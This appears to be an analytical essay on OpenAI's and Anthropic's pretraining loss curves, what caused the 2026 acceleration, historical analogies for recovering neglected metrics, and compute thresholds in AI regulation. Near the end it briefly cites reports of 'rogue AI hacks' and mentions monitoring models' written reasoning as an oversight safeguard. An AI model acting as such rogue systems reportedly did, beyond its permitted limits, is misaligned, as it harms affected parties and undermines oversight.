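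Kaplan, of Anthropic, gives the same explanation. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the index and almost no change in loss. Other attributes of AI models therefore kept improving in these years, as the power of cars did while their fuel economy stood still.

In early 2026, loss began to fall several times faster, but progress on the index did not speed up to match. The top score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 155.1 in December 2025, a pace of 14.8 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a pace of 15.0 points a year. This comparison covers all companies and leaves out the GPT-6 models, so it could miss a later acceleration.

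METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason for the mismatch on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The balance between these two strengths has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and the index lets models use extra tokens freely. Scores could therefore have risen steadily, first because models learned to use long outputs and later because their base models got better.

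A shift of effort between two attributes would produce roughly this pattern if the trade-off surface moved outward at a constant pace. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer this shift only as a possible explanation, and an index that combines the two strengths cannot show how much each contributed. A delay could also explain the mismatch, because developers may need time to adapt their post-training to a new base model.

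### Tokenizers and a small test

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but says that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. It adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Such a change could hide progress. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it usually cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens. If a model needs the same total amount of information to encode a text but spreads it over $n'$ tokens instead of $n$, its loss per token becomes

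$$L' = L \times \frac{n}{n'}$$

If a new tokenizer cut the same text into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Left uncorrected, this change would have hidden 0.05 of real improvement, about a third of the fall from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model. It could therefore explain part of the flat stretch. A tokenizer change could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again, this time to a tokenizer that cut the text into more tokens.

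The small test set is a less serious problem. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects all their losses similarly. This makes the differences between models more reliable than the individual losses. Chance alone is unlikely to produce three flat years followed by a run of improvements.

The unknown floor, the loss a perfect predictor would have, matters more for interpreting these results. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the newer model is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed about half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, OpenAI has removed only about a quarter.

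### Why code may be a special case

A model's loss depends on the kind of text as well as on the model. Magic, a company that develops coding models, tested several open base models on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to maths problems. It reports loss in bits per byte, which avoids the tokenizer problem because every model faces the same number of bytes. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) includes these results:

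| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Magic, about 10²³ operations | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, about 10²⁴ operations | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's models have almost the same loss on code and research papers, but NVIDIA's loss is 9 percent lower on maths. The code results alone would not show this difference.

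OpenAI's series has the same limitation. If the company put more code into its training data in 2026, its loss on code would have fallen faster than its loss on ordinary prose. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the "fairly boring" choices that still improve pretraining. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models might also predict it unusually well. But Anthropic's loss on a different text also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which suggests that the choice of test doesn't fully explain the change.

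### More compute, better data or better methods

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses the same compute better. Magic's smaller model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with 48 times less compute, at a cost of about half a million dollars. Two models with the same loss can therefore reflect very different amounts of effort. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each of its models, so outsiders can't draw the plot against training compute that Raschka asked for.

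Magic's results also allow a rough estimate of how much compute OpenAI's improvement would have taken. Over three roughly tenfold increases in compute, Magic's loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194, or by 10, 9 and 4 percent. OpenAI's loss fell by 16 percent from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model.

If loss falls 9 or 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with fixed methods would need 60 to 80 times as much compute. That training run would be huge, but perhaps possible by late 2026. If loss falls only 4 percent, the developer would need tens of thousands of times as much, more than any company has. So better data or methods very probably contributed to the improvement.

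Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how fast model-building recipes and training data improve. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, including 2019 recipes with 2025 data and 2025 recipes with 2019 data. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss.

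Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

If OpenAI's methods had improved at that pace between GPT-4 and autumn 2026, the improvement would have been equivalent to using about nine times as much compute. Reaching the factor of 60 to 80 would have required another factor of six to nine from larger training runs, slightly less than the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Three and a half years of ordinary research and a training run about as large as GPT-4.5's could therefore roughly account for the whole fall in loss. This estimate relies on Magic's more favourable results and assumes that gains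 on benchmarks carry over to loss, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. If it is roughly right, the size of the improvement since GPT-4 is not surprising in itself, but it is still unclear why so much of it arrived in one year.

Patel and Han's division between data and models may not hold for OpenAI. The largest training runs in their study used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments at this scale can't measure.

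Other companies' methods have improved faster than 1.9 times a year. Magic cites gains in compute efficiency over Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, of 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, released nine months after K2, and 2.5 times for Kimi K3, released a year after K2. Magic attributes its own progress to dozens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Some of OpenAI's improvement in 2026 may therefore have come from advances the whole industry was making.

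### AI help with research

AI models now do part of the work of developing new models, which could have sped up pretraining research. The best evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

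In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist gave a different explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and was about the same size. Each company may have sped up just once, when it started to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

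This objection to METR's account of the capability scores is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the losses. Reinforcement learning hardly changes a model's pretraining loss, so if Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, something else must have caused it. Help from AI could be the cause. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

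For OpenAI, AI help looks too small to be the main cause of the faster fall. Doubling the earlier pace would have given a fall of 0.044 a year, and tripling it would have given 0.066, compared with the actual 0.156. METR's estimate is for capabilities at a different company, so the comparison is loose. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also writes that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If AI had already produced one at OpenAI, he would probably have mentioned it when he published the curve.

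### The case for returned effort

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had also built up more computing capacity than its earlier training runs had used. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more bigger runs that partly overlapped.

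gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The argument is persuasive because it accounts for the timing. The loss turned in February 2026, within about eight months of the start of the pretraining effort that Mark Chen described. It also accounts for the contrast with Anthropic, which had not stopped improving its loss and so had less to catch up on.

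The size of the drop is also consistent with steady research progress. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year on average. If OpenAI's researchers had been finding improvements worth that much every year, but the company had put almost none of them into a released base model before 2026, log-perplexity would have stayed flat for years and then dropped steeply.

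gw's evidence is less independent than it looks, however. The source for the failed attempts is the same article by Kourabi and Patel that reported OpenAI's "pretraining problems", and Brockman had a new model to promote. More importantly, a failed attempt is not redirected effort. A company that gave its chips and best researchers to reinforcement learning because that paid better made a choice. A company that tried to train a larger base model and could not get it to work ran into an obstacle, even if it later overcame it. Magic had trouble of this kind, when its first large pretraining runs "kept blowing up" until it had fixed numerical errors and other bugs.

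OpenAI probably both chose to put less effort into pretraining and had trouble with it. It had good reason to favour reinforcement learning in 2024, and trouble with pretraining would have strengthened that preference. The published losses are strong evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit, and they fit a period of neglect followed by renewed effort, but they cannot show how much of the neglect was deliberate. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many researchers and chips OpenAI assigned to pretraining each year, and when it started and abandoned the runs that never became products.

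The next few models will help separate the remaining explanations. A backlog of unused research and spare chips can only be used up once, so if that was the main cause, the loss should soon fall more slowly than 0.156 a year. If AI help or a lasting improvement in methods caused the fast pace, it should continue through 2027, at least until the loss gets close to its floor.

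## How quickly a neglected metric can recover

How quickly a neglected metric recovers depends largely on what producers have to change first, which may be a sailing schedule, a product design, workforce skills or the cost of improving the metric. A container line can speed up its ships within days. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly about eight months after the company put a new team on pretraining. Airliners cruise no faster than they did sixty years ago.

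### Long waits and large steps

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, for about 32 years each on average. Its "Step And Wait" model, which treats progress as jumps separated by periods without improvement, predicted performance better than smooth curves did, including S-curves. An analyst who fits an S-curve to a flat stretch will usually forecast that the metric will stay flat, whereas this model allows for another jump.

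Technologies with long average waits between improvements also tended to improve in large steps. Sood and colleagues suggest that a long wait gives companies time to develop a better product, and that companies may hold a product back until selling it is profitable. Some of a flat stretch may therefore be unfinished or unreleased work. OpenAI's curve fits this pattern. It was flat for almost three years before what Don't Worry About the Vase calls a "huge leap" from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. But the finding concerns the size of the next improvement, so it doesn't show whether a technology at its ceiling will ever improve again.

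Waits were longer and steps were smaller in markets with more competing technologies, possibly because money, researchers and laboratories are limited in the short run, so each technology gets less of them. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are stages in building the same product, but they similarly compete for chips and staff.

### Advances and equipment that are ready to use

A metric recovers faster if work done for other purposes has meanwhile solved some of the problems limiting it. In magnetic storage, according to Sood and colleagues, some of the gains in density came from advances in semiconductors, fibre optics and microelectronics. Similarly, carmakers widely adopted fuel injection to control emissions, then used it to get more power.

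Pretraining also benefited from work done elsewhere. Patel and Han estimate that better public data and model designs reduced the compute needed for a given result 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 percent a year. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 2.8 each year, or 8 over two years. A laboratory that did no pretraining research during those two years could still have returned to it and reached the same result for much less money. The 1.9-fold estimate comes from very small models, so the true factor for a large laboratory may be quite different.

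Idle capacity also allows a quick gain, but for a different reason: producers can use it without building anything. Most container ships sail below their maximum speed, so their engines have power to spare. OpenAI had more chips than its earlier training runs had used, according to gw. The gain ends once the spare capacity is fully in use.

Some companies may also have kept working on the metric while the leaders worked on something else. Bosch was already selling fuel injection when emission limits made most carmakers want it. In pretraining, Magic matched DeepSeek's base model and then scaled up the same recipe. The larger run cost about $4 million, and Magic estimates that training an equally capable model with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

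Mirendil, a startup that develops AI models for scientists, reports that one researcher built a base model in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The company itself raised far more, $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, previously helped start Anthropic's effort to automate parts of its research with custom AI tools.

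A small team with public methods, rented chips and experience from a large laboratory can evidently build a base model within months. Doing so is a much smaller achievement than catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 probably took hundreds of millions of dollars of compute. Still, Magic's and Mirendil's results make it unlikely that a large company returning to pretraining would need years to relearn the basics.

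### What Lockheed's factory forgot

Factories can lose skills fast. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and at first each one took fewer hours of labour than the last. The 112th aircraft needed 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours started to rise, and they reached another peak with the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

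Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's labour records for every aircraft to find out why. The standard learning curve assumes that experience only accumulates. Benkard let it fade:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}, \qquad L = A\,E^{\theta}$$

Here $E_t$ is the factory's experience in month $t$, $q_{t-1}$ is the number of aircraft it built the month before, and $\delta$ is the share of experience that carries over from one month to the next. $L$ is the labour needed for one aircraft, $A$ is a constant, and $\theta$ is negative because experience reduces the labour needed.

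Benkard estimated $\delta$, the share of its experience a factory keeps from one month to the next, at 0.96, so a factory that produced nothing for a year would keep only 61 percent of its experience. Doubling a factory's experience would cut the labour per aircraft by 35 to 40 percent.

These estimates imply a slow recovery. Suppose that a factory has built two aircraft a month for many years, stops for twelve months and then returns to its old pace:

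| | Experience | Extra labour per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 50 | – |
| After 12 months without production | 31 | 36–43% |
| 12 months after the restart | 38 | 18–22% |
| 24 months after the restart | 43 | 10–12% |

The gap in experience shrinks by only 4 percent a month, the same rate at which unused experience fades, so closing half of it takes 17 months.

At Lockheed, output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and the company laid people off when orders fell. Under the union's seniority rules, filling a single vacancy could move as many as ten workers into new jobs. Many of them had to be retrained despite years at the company, so the factory could lose skills even if no individual forgot much.

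Benkard tested several other explanations. A strike in late 1977 had little effect on the schedule because production was already very low. The cost of speeding up the production line seemed to matter a little, but this effect disappeared once the model included forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, returned to the question of whether workers really forget when production slows down or whether other disruptions raise the cost.

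### The Liberty ships

The best-known estimates of forgetting come from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. According to the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month. At those rates, only about 3 to 14 percent would be left after a year.

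Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much smaller losses. The richer data let him account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, which can look like forgetting. The blog post gives his revised rate as 3 to 6 percent a month, but Thompson writes that the true rate "may well be zero".

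| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 3–6%, possibly none | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% |

According to the blog post, a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at Thompson's rate, but this is true only if the rate is near 6 percent. The large revision also makes Benkard's figure seem less reliable, since it comes from one factory with unusual seniority rules. However, his model fits the rise in labour after the 112th aircraft very well, unlike the ordinary learning curve.

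### How research know-how differs

Unlike riveters, researchers can preserve much of what they know. A laboratory keeps its training code, data and experimental results, and a new employee can run the same code two years later. Competitors and universities also publish methods that anyone can copy. Research know-how should therefore fade more slowly than a factory's, and a laboratory's stock of ideas can even grow while its products stop improving. This happened at OpenAI if gw is right that the company had two years of pretraining research that its released models had hardly used.

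Running a very large training job is closer to factory work. Engineers have to notice that something is going wrong, find the cause among thousands of chips and decide whether to restart. They learn this partly by doing it, and few companies get to do it often. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, notes that forgetting may be considerable for procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, but negligible for continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle. Its paid subjects practised on a mechanical apparatus for four to eight hours and came back up to 114 days later. Managing a training run is mostly procedural, so engineers may forget a considerable amount between runs, although an experiment so different from their work is only weak evidence of this.

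OpenAI had not been away from this work for long. It released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, in February 2025 and was rebuilding its pretraining effort by the middle of that year. Even if a laboratory lost skills as fast as Lockheed did, at 4 percent a month, OpenAI would have lost less than a third of its skills in eight months.

Benkard's other main result may be more relevant to a company that changes direction. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978 and built it in the same plants, but only about 70 percent of the production tasks were common to both versions. Benkard treats this as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. By analogy, researchers who have spent two years on reinforcement learning bring only some of their experience back to pretraining. No comparable study has measured that share, so the 70 percent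 figure is only a hint.

### Designs built for the other goal

Equipment can delay a recovery for longer than lost skills do. Container ships designed for moderate speeds stay in service for decades, carmakers redesign a model only every few years, and airliner makers expect few new types before the mid-2030s.

AI laboratories can change direction more easily than shipping lines because they can use many of the same chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Epoch AI notes that scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, but that investment remains useful because a better base model also needs post-training. A shipping line that returns to high speeds benefits much less from a hull shaped for low ones.

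The main limit on a laboratory is that its chips are usually busy. OpenAI could not have moved chips from inference to pretraining without turning customers away.

### Costs that stay high

Some metrics could recover quickly, since producers already have the skills and equipment, but they stay flat because the cost of improving them has not fallen. Ship speed is the clearest example. Shipping lines sped up only slightly in the boom of 2021 and 2022, although their ships' engines had power to spare.

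Extra speed also remains expensive for airliners and chips, but pretraining became cheaper because chips and methods both improved while OpenAI was concentrating on reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning was losing its main advantage, which was that laboratories had spent so little on it.

### Recovery times compared

The table puts OpenAI's pretraining loss alongside the earlier cases, with the fastest recoveries first.

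| Metric | Counted from | Recovery | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating speed at sea | Boom of 2021–2022 | Possible within days, but at most 4% | Spare engine power, costly fuel and congested ports |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI | Renewed effort in mid-2025 | About 8 months | Probably unused research and spare chips |
| iPhone camera resolution | Last 12-megapixel Pro model, 2021 | 1 year to a 48-megapixel sensor, 2 years to 24-megapixel photos by default | A larger sensor that can combine its pixels in poor light |
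| Car power | Low point in 1981 | 10 years to regain the 1975 level | Better engines, cheaper gasoline and gradual redesigns |
| Chip clock rate | Pentium 4 at 3.8 GHz | About 20 years for a 60% gain | Heat, and designs with more cores |
| Airliner cruise speed | Jets of the 1960s | None | Fuel use rises steeply with speed |

The rows measure recovery from different starting points. For pretraining, the count starts when the company renewed its effort. For cars, it starts when power was at its lowest, because nobody can date when carmakers as a whole turned back to performance. For Apple's new sensor, it covers the one year between models, which is shorter than the development time because Apple must have begun work well before 2022.

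Even so, the order makes sense. The quickest recoveries needed only equipment already in place or a component that fitted into the next model. Car power took longer because new technology had to spread through a whole industry's engines. The two slowest metrics are those where each further gain still produces a lot of extra heat or uses a lot of extra fuel.

### Why OpenAI's eight months prove little

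The starting date is the least well-supported part of OpenAI's row. It comes from Mark Chen's remark in December 2025 that the company had spent the past half year strengthening its pretraining. Cotra and Denain date the turn in the loss to February 2026. But gw says OpenAI had been trying and failing to scale up pretraining for two years before that. If we count from the first of those attempts, the recovery took more than two years.

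The eight months also left little time for new research. The largest training runs last three or four months, according to gw, and a base model needs some post-training before release. If the first improved model came from a run of that length, OpenAI's new team had at most four or five months to find and test improvements before the run began. The team very likely relied heavily on existing work. A company without such work to draw on could take much longer.

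We also know about this recovery because it succeeded. A company whose renewed effort failed would have little reason to publish the results, so other attempts may have taken longer or failed. Anthropic's loss had never gone flat, so it is not a second example of recovery. Its loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, so some of OpenAI's improvement may have come from advances that reached both companies.

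In the capability scores that nostalgebraist compared, the industry's best score began to rise faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models were improving more quickly and setting the record. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, so anyone who had applied OpenAI's date to the whole industry would have been wrong about Anthropic by a year.

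## Why the numbers observers watch differ from what producers pursue

OpenAI used to number its models by how much compute went into training them. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes that quotes the company's staff, each whole number stood for a 100-fold increase. OpenAI broke that convention with GPT-5, which it trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders have sensible reasons to keep using an old metric. Anyone could read a processor's clock rate off the box, but comparing two chips on real programs took work. An old metric also has a long record, and switching to a better one makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, as happened when carmakers replaced gross horsepower with net. The old metric was also once a good guide. When cameras had one megapixel, for example, adding two more made prints sharper.

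Producers care about profit, or about how useful the product is. Both depend on many attributes, so producers neglect the number that reviewers watch when work on another attribute would increase profit or usefulness more.

Sometimes producers drop a number because it no longer separates good products from better ones. Understanding AI describes this happening with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

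### Paying for one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding one measurable task can do harm. A school, for example, can measure test scores but not how much curiosity a teacher encourages. Let $t_1$ be the teacher's effort on test scores, $t_2$ the effort on curiosity, and $C$ what the effort costs the teacher in fatigue and lost time. If the school pays a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$, the teacher will choose

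$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2} = 0$$

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. An invented cost function with this property is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 15(t_1 + t_2)$$

The third term makes the tasks compete, since effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. Solving the two conditions gives:

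| Bonus | Effort on test scores | Effort on curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |

The school gains four units of one and loses two of the other. If a unit of curiosity is worth more than two units of test scores, the bonus makes the school worse off, even though test scores have risen by 40 percent. In the general model, the best bonus is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

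where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ how quickly the cost of the second task rises with its own effort. When the expression is negative, the employer should pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the work well.

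Buyers who choose a camera by its megapixel count, as in Hsee and colleagues' experiments, are in effect paying such a bonus. The model also covers tasks where work on one makes the other easier. $C_{12}$ is then negative, and rewarding one task increases effort on both.

### Correcting prices for quality

Statisticians who measure inflation have to deal with products that change in many ways at once. One method is the hedonic price index, which starts from a regression such as

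$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + b_1\ln(\text{speed}) + b_2\ln(\text{memory}) + T_t + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a typical laptop costs $1,000 both this year and next, but next year's has 50 percent more memory. If $b_2$ is 0.3, buyers would normally pay 13 percent more for that memory, so the price of a laptop of constant quality has fallen by 11 percent. Because the index weights each attribute by what buyers pay for it, it can capture progress that a single headline metric misses.

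In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured microprocessor prices with a hedonic index that used benchmark scores as the measure of quality. They found that prices were still falling fast, although the official American index had almost stopped falling. The official index compared each chip's price with the same chip's earlier price, and Intel had largely stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale.

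The method fails when the equation leaves out the attribute that improved. If laptop makers spend a year improving battery life, the index above will show no progress. A new ability, such as taking photos by candlelight, has no earlier price to compare with. Buyers may also overpay for a specification that does little for them, and the index will still count it as quality. What counts as quality is also partly a choice. American statisticians treated the cost of cars' emission controls as an improvement in the car until 1999.

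Studies of how fast AI prices have fallen similarly track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, so they are only as reliable as the benchmark.

### Five measures of AI progress

Pretraining loss is unusual because producers watch it closely too. OpenAI's staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's own code. But customers never see the number or pay for it.

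The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to what customers buy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that model $m$ will score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The researchers estimate all three from the published results. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

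The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Size, and roughly the cost of running the model | Quality of data and training | Secret at the leading companies |
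| Training compute | Resources used in training | Better methods, and computing used to answer requests | Under 10²⁶ operations for most Claude models of 2026 |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts text | Post-training | 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, on different texts |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark performance after all training | Cost, and work that no benchmark covers | 174 for Fable 5.2 |
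| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance work | Partial success, and other kinds of work | 41.3% for Fable 5.2 |

The loss figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Parameter counts are mostly guesswork. For example, in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion because of a single statement from the company.

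A point on the Epoch index has no fixed practical value. Even two models from one company can score close together on it and far apart on a measure of completed work. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, a gap smaller than two months of recent progress. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable completes about twice as many projects as Opus (41.3 percent against roughly 21). A freelance project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so a small gain in reliability can turn many near misses into successes.

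Anthropic's scores, like OpenAI's, have risen while loss stayed flat. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. This flat stretch was short, and Anthropic's loss fell over the longer period.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators chose training compute when it was a good guide to capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according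 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, some far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN.

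The word "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* had put Mythos at about 10²⁷. The statement does show that a company can release very capable models that fall below the Californian line, but Anthropic's strongest models may be above it.

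McCandlish's explanation is that better algorithms have produced much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper on the index, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate a fixed threshold goes out of date fast. In the 15 months after California passed SB 53, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of

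$$6^{15/12} \approx 9.4$$

Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. By this estimate, the change would only restore the level of capability at which SB 53 originally applied, and legislators would need to make another tenfold cut in early 2028. Under Patel and Han's slower estimate, a factor of 1.9 a year, legislators would have more than three and a half years between cuts.

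A threshold also misses progress that comes from other sources. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pretraining scale just as companies turned to reasoning at inference. Computing used to answer requests doesn't count towards the thresholds. McCandlish says that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already excluded from the rules an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls a mistake.

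The main argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it has practical advantages no benchmark fully shares. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, so regulators can act before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips. Small developers can see that a law doesn't apply to them without paying for an evaluation.

Compute still limits what developers can do. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A government could therefore count a company's total compute instead of one model's. Nesov adds that the most dangerous abilities may still need a large run. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient,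 matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

International agreements have a harder problem, because a country that wanted to cheat could hide a small cluster of chips more easily than a large one. backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters.

The alternative is to measure capability directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to do this, for instance with the Epoch index plus some private benchmarks that developers can't train for. These measurements would detect an efficient model, but only after its developer had trained it.

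Using a lower compute threshold to trigger a capability test seems better than using either measure alone. McCandlish expects a limit of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the proposal more credible. He reasons that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but this claim flatters Anthropic, and he can't verify it without access to the competitors' figures.

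### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would limit loss instead of compute, and each limit would apply until developers could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model of November was already at 0.732. If log-perplexity kept falling at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, the company would reach that range in two and a half to four months.

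Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. It also keeps falling after benchmarks have become too easy, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning.

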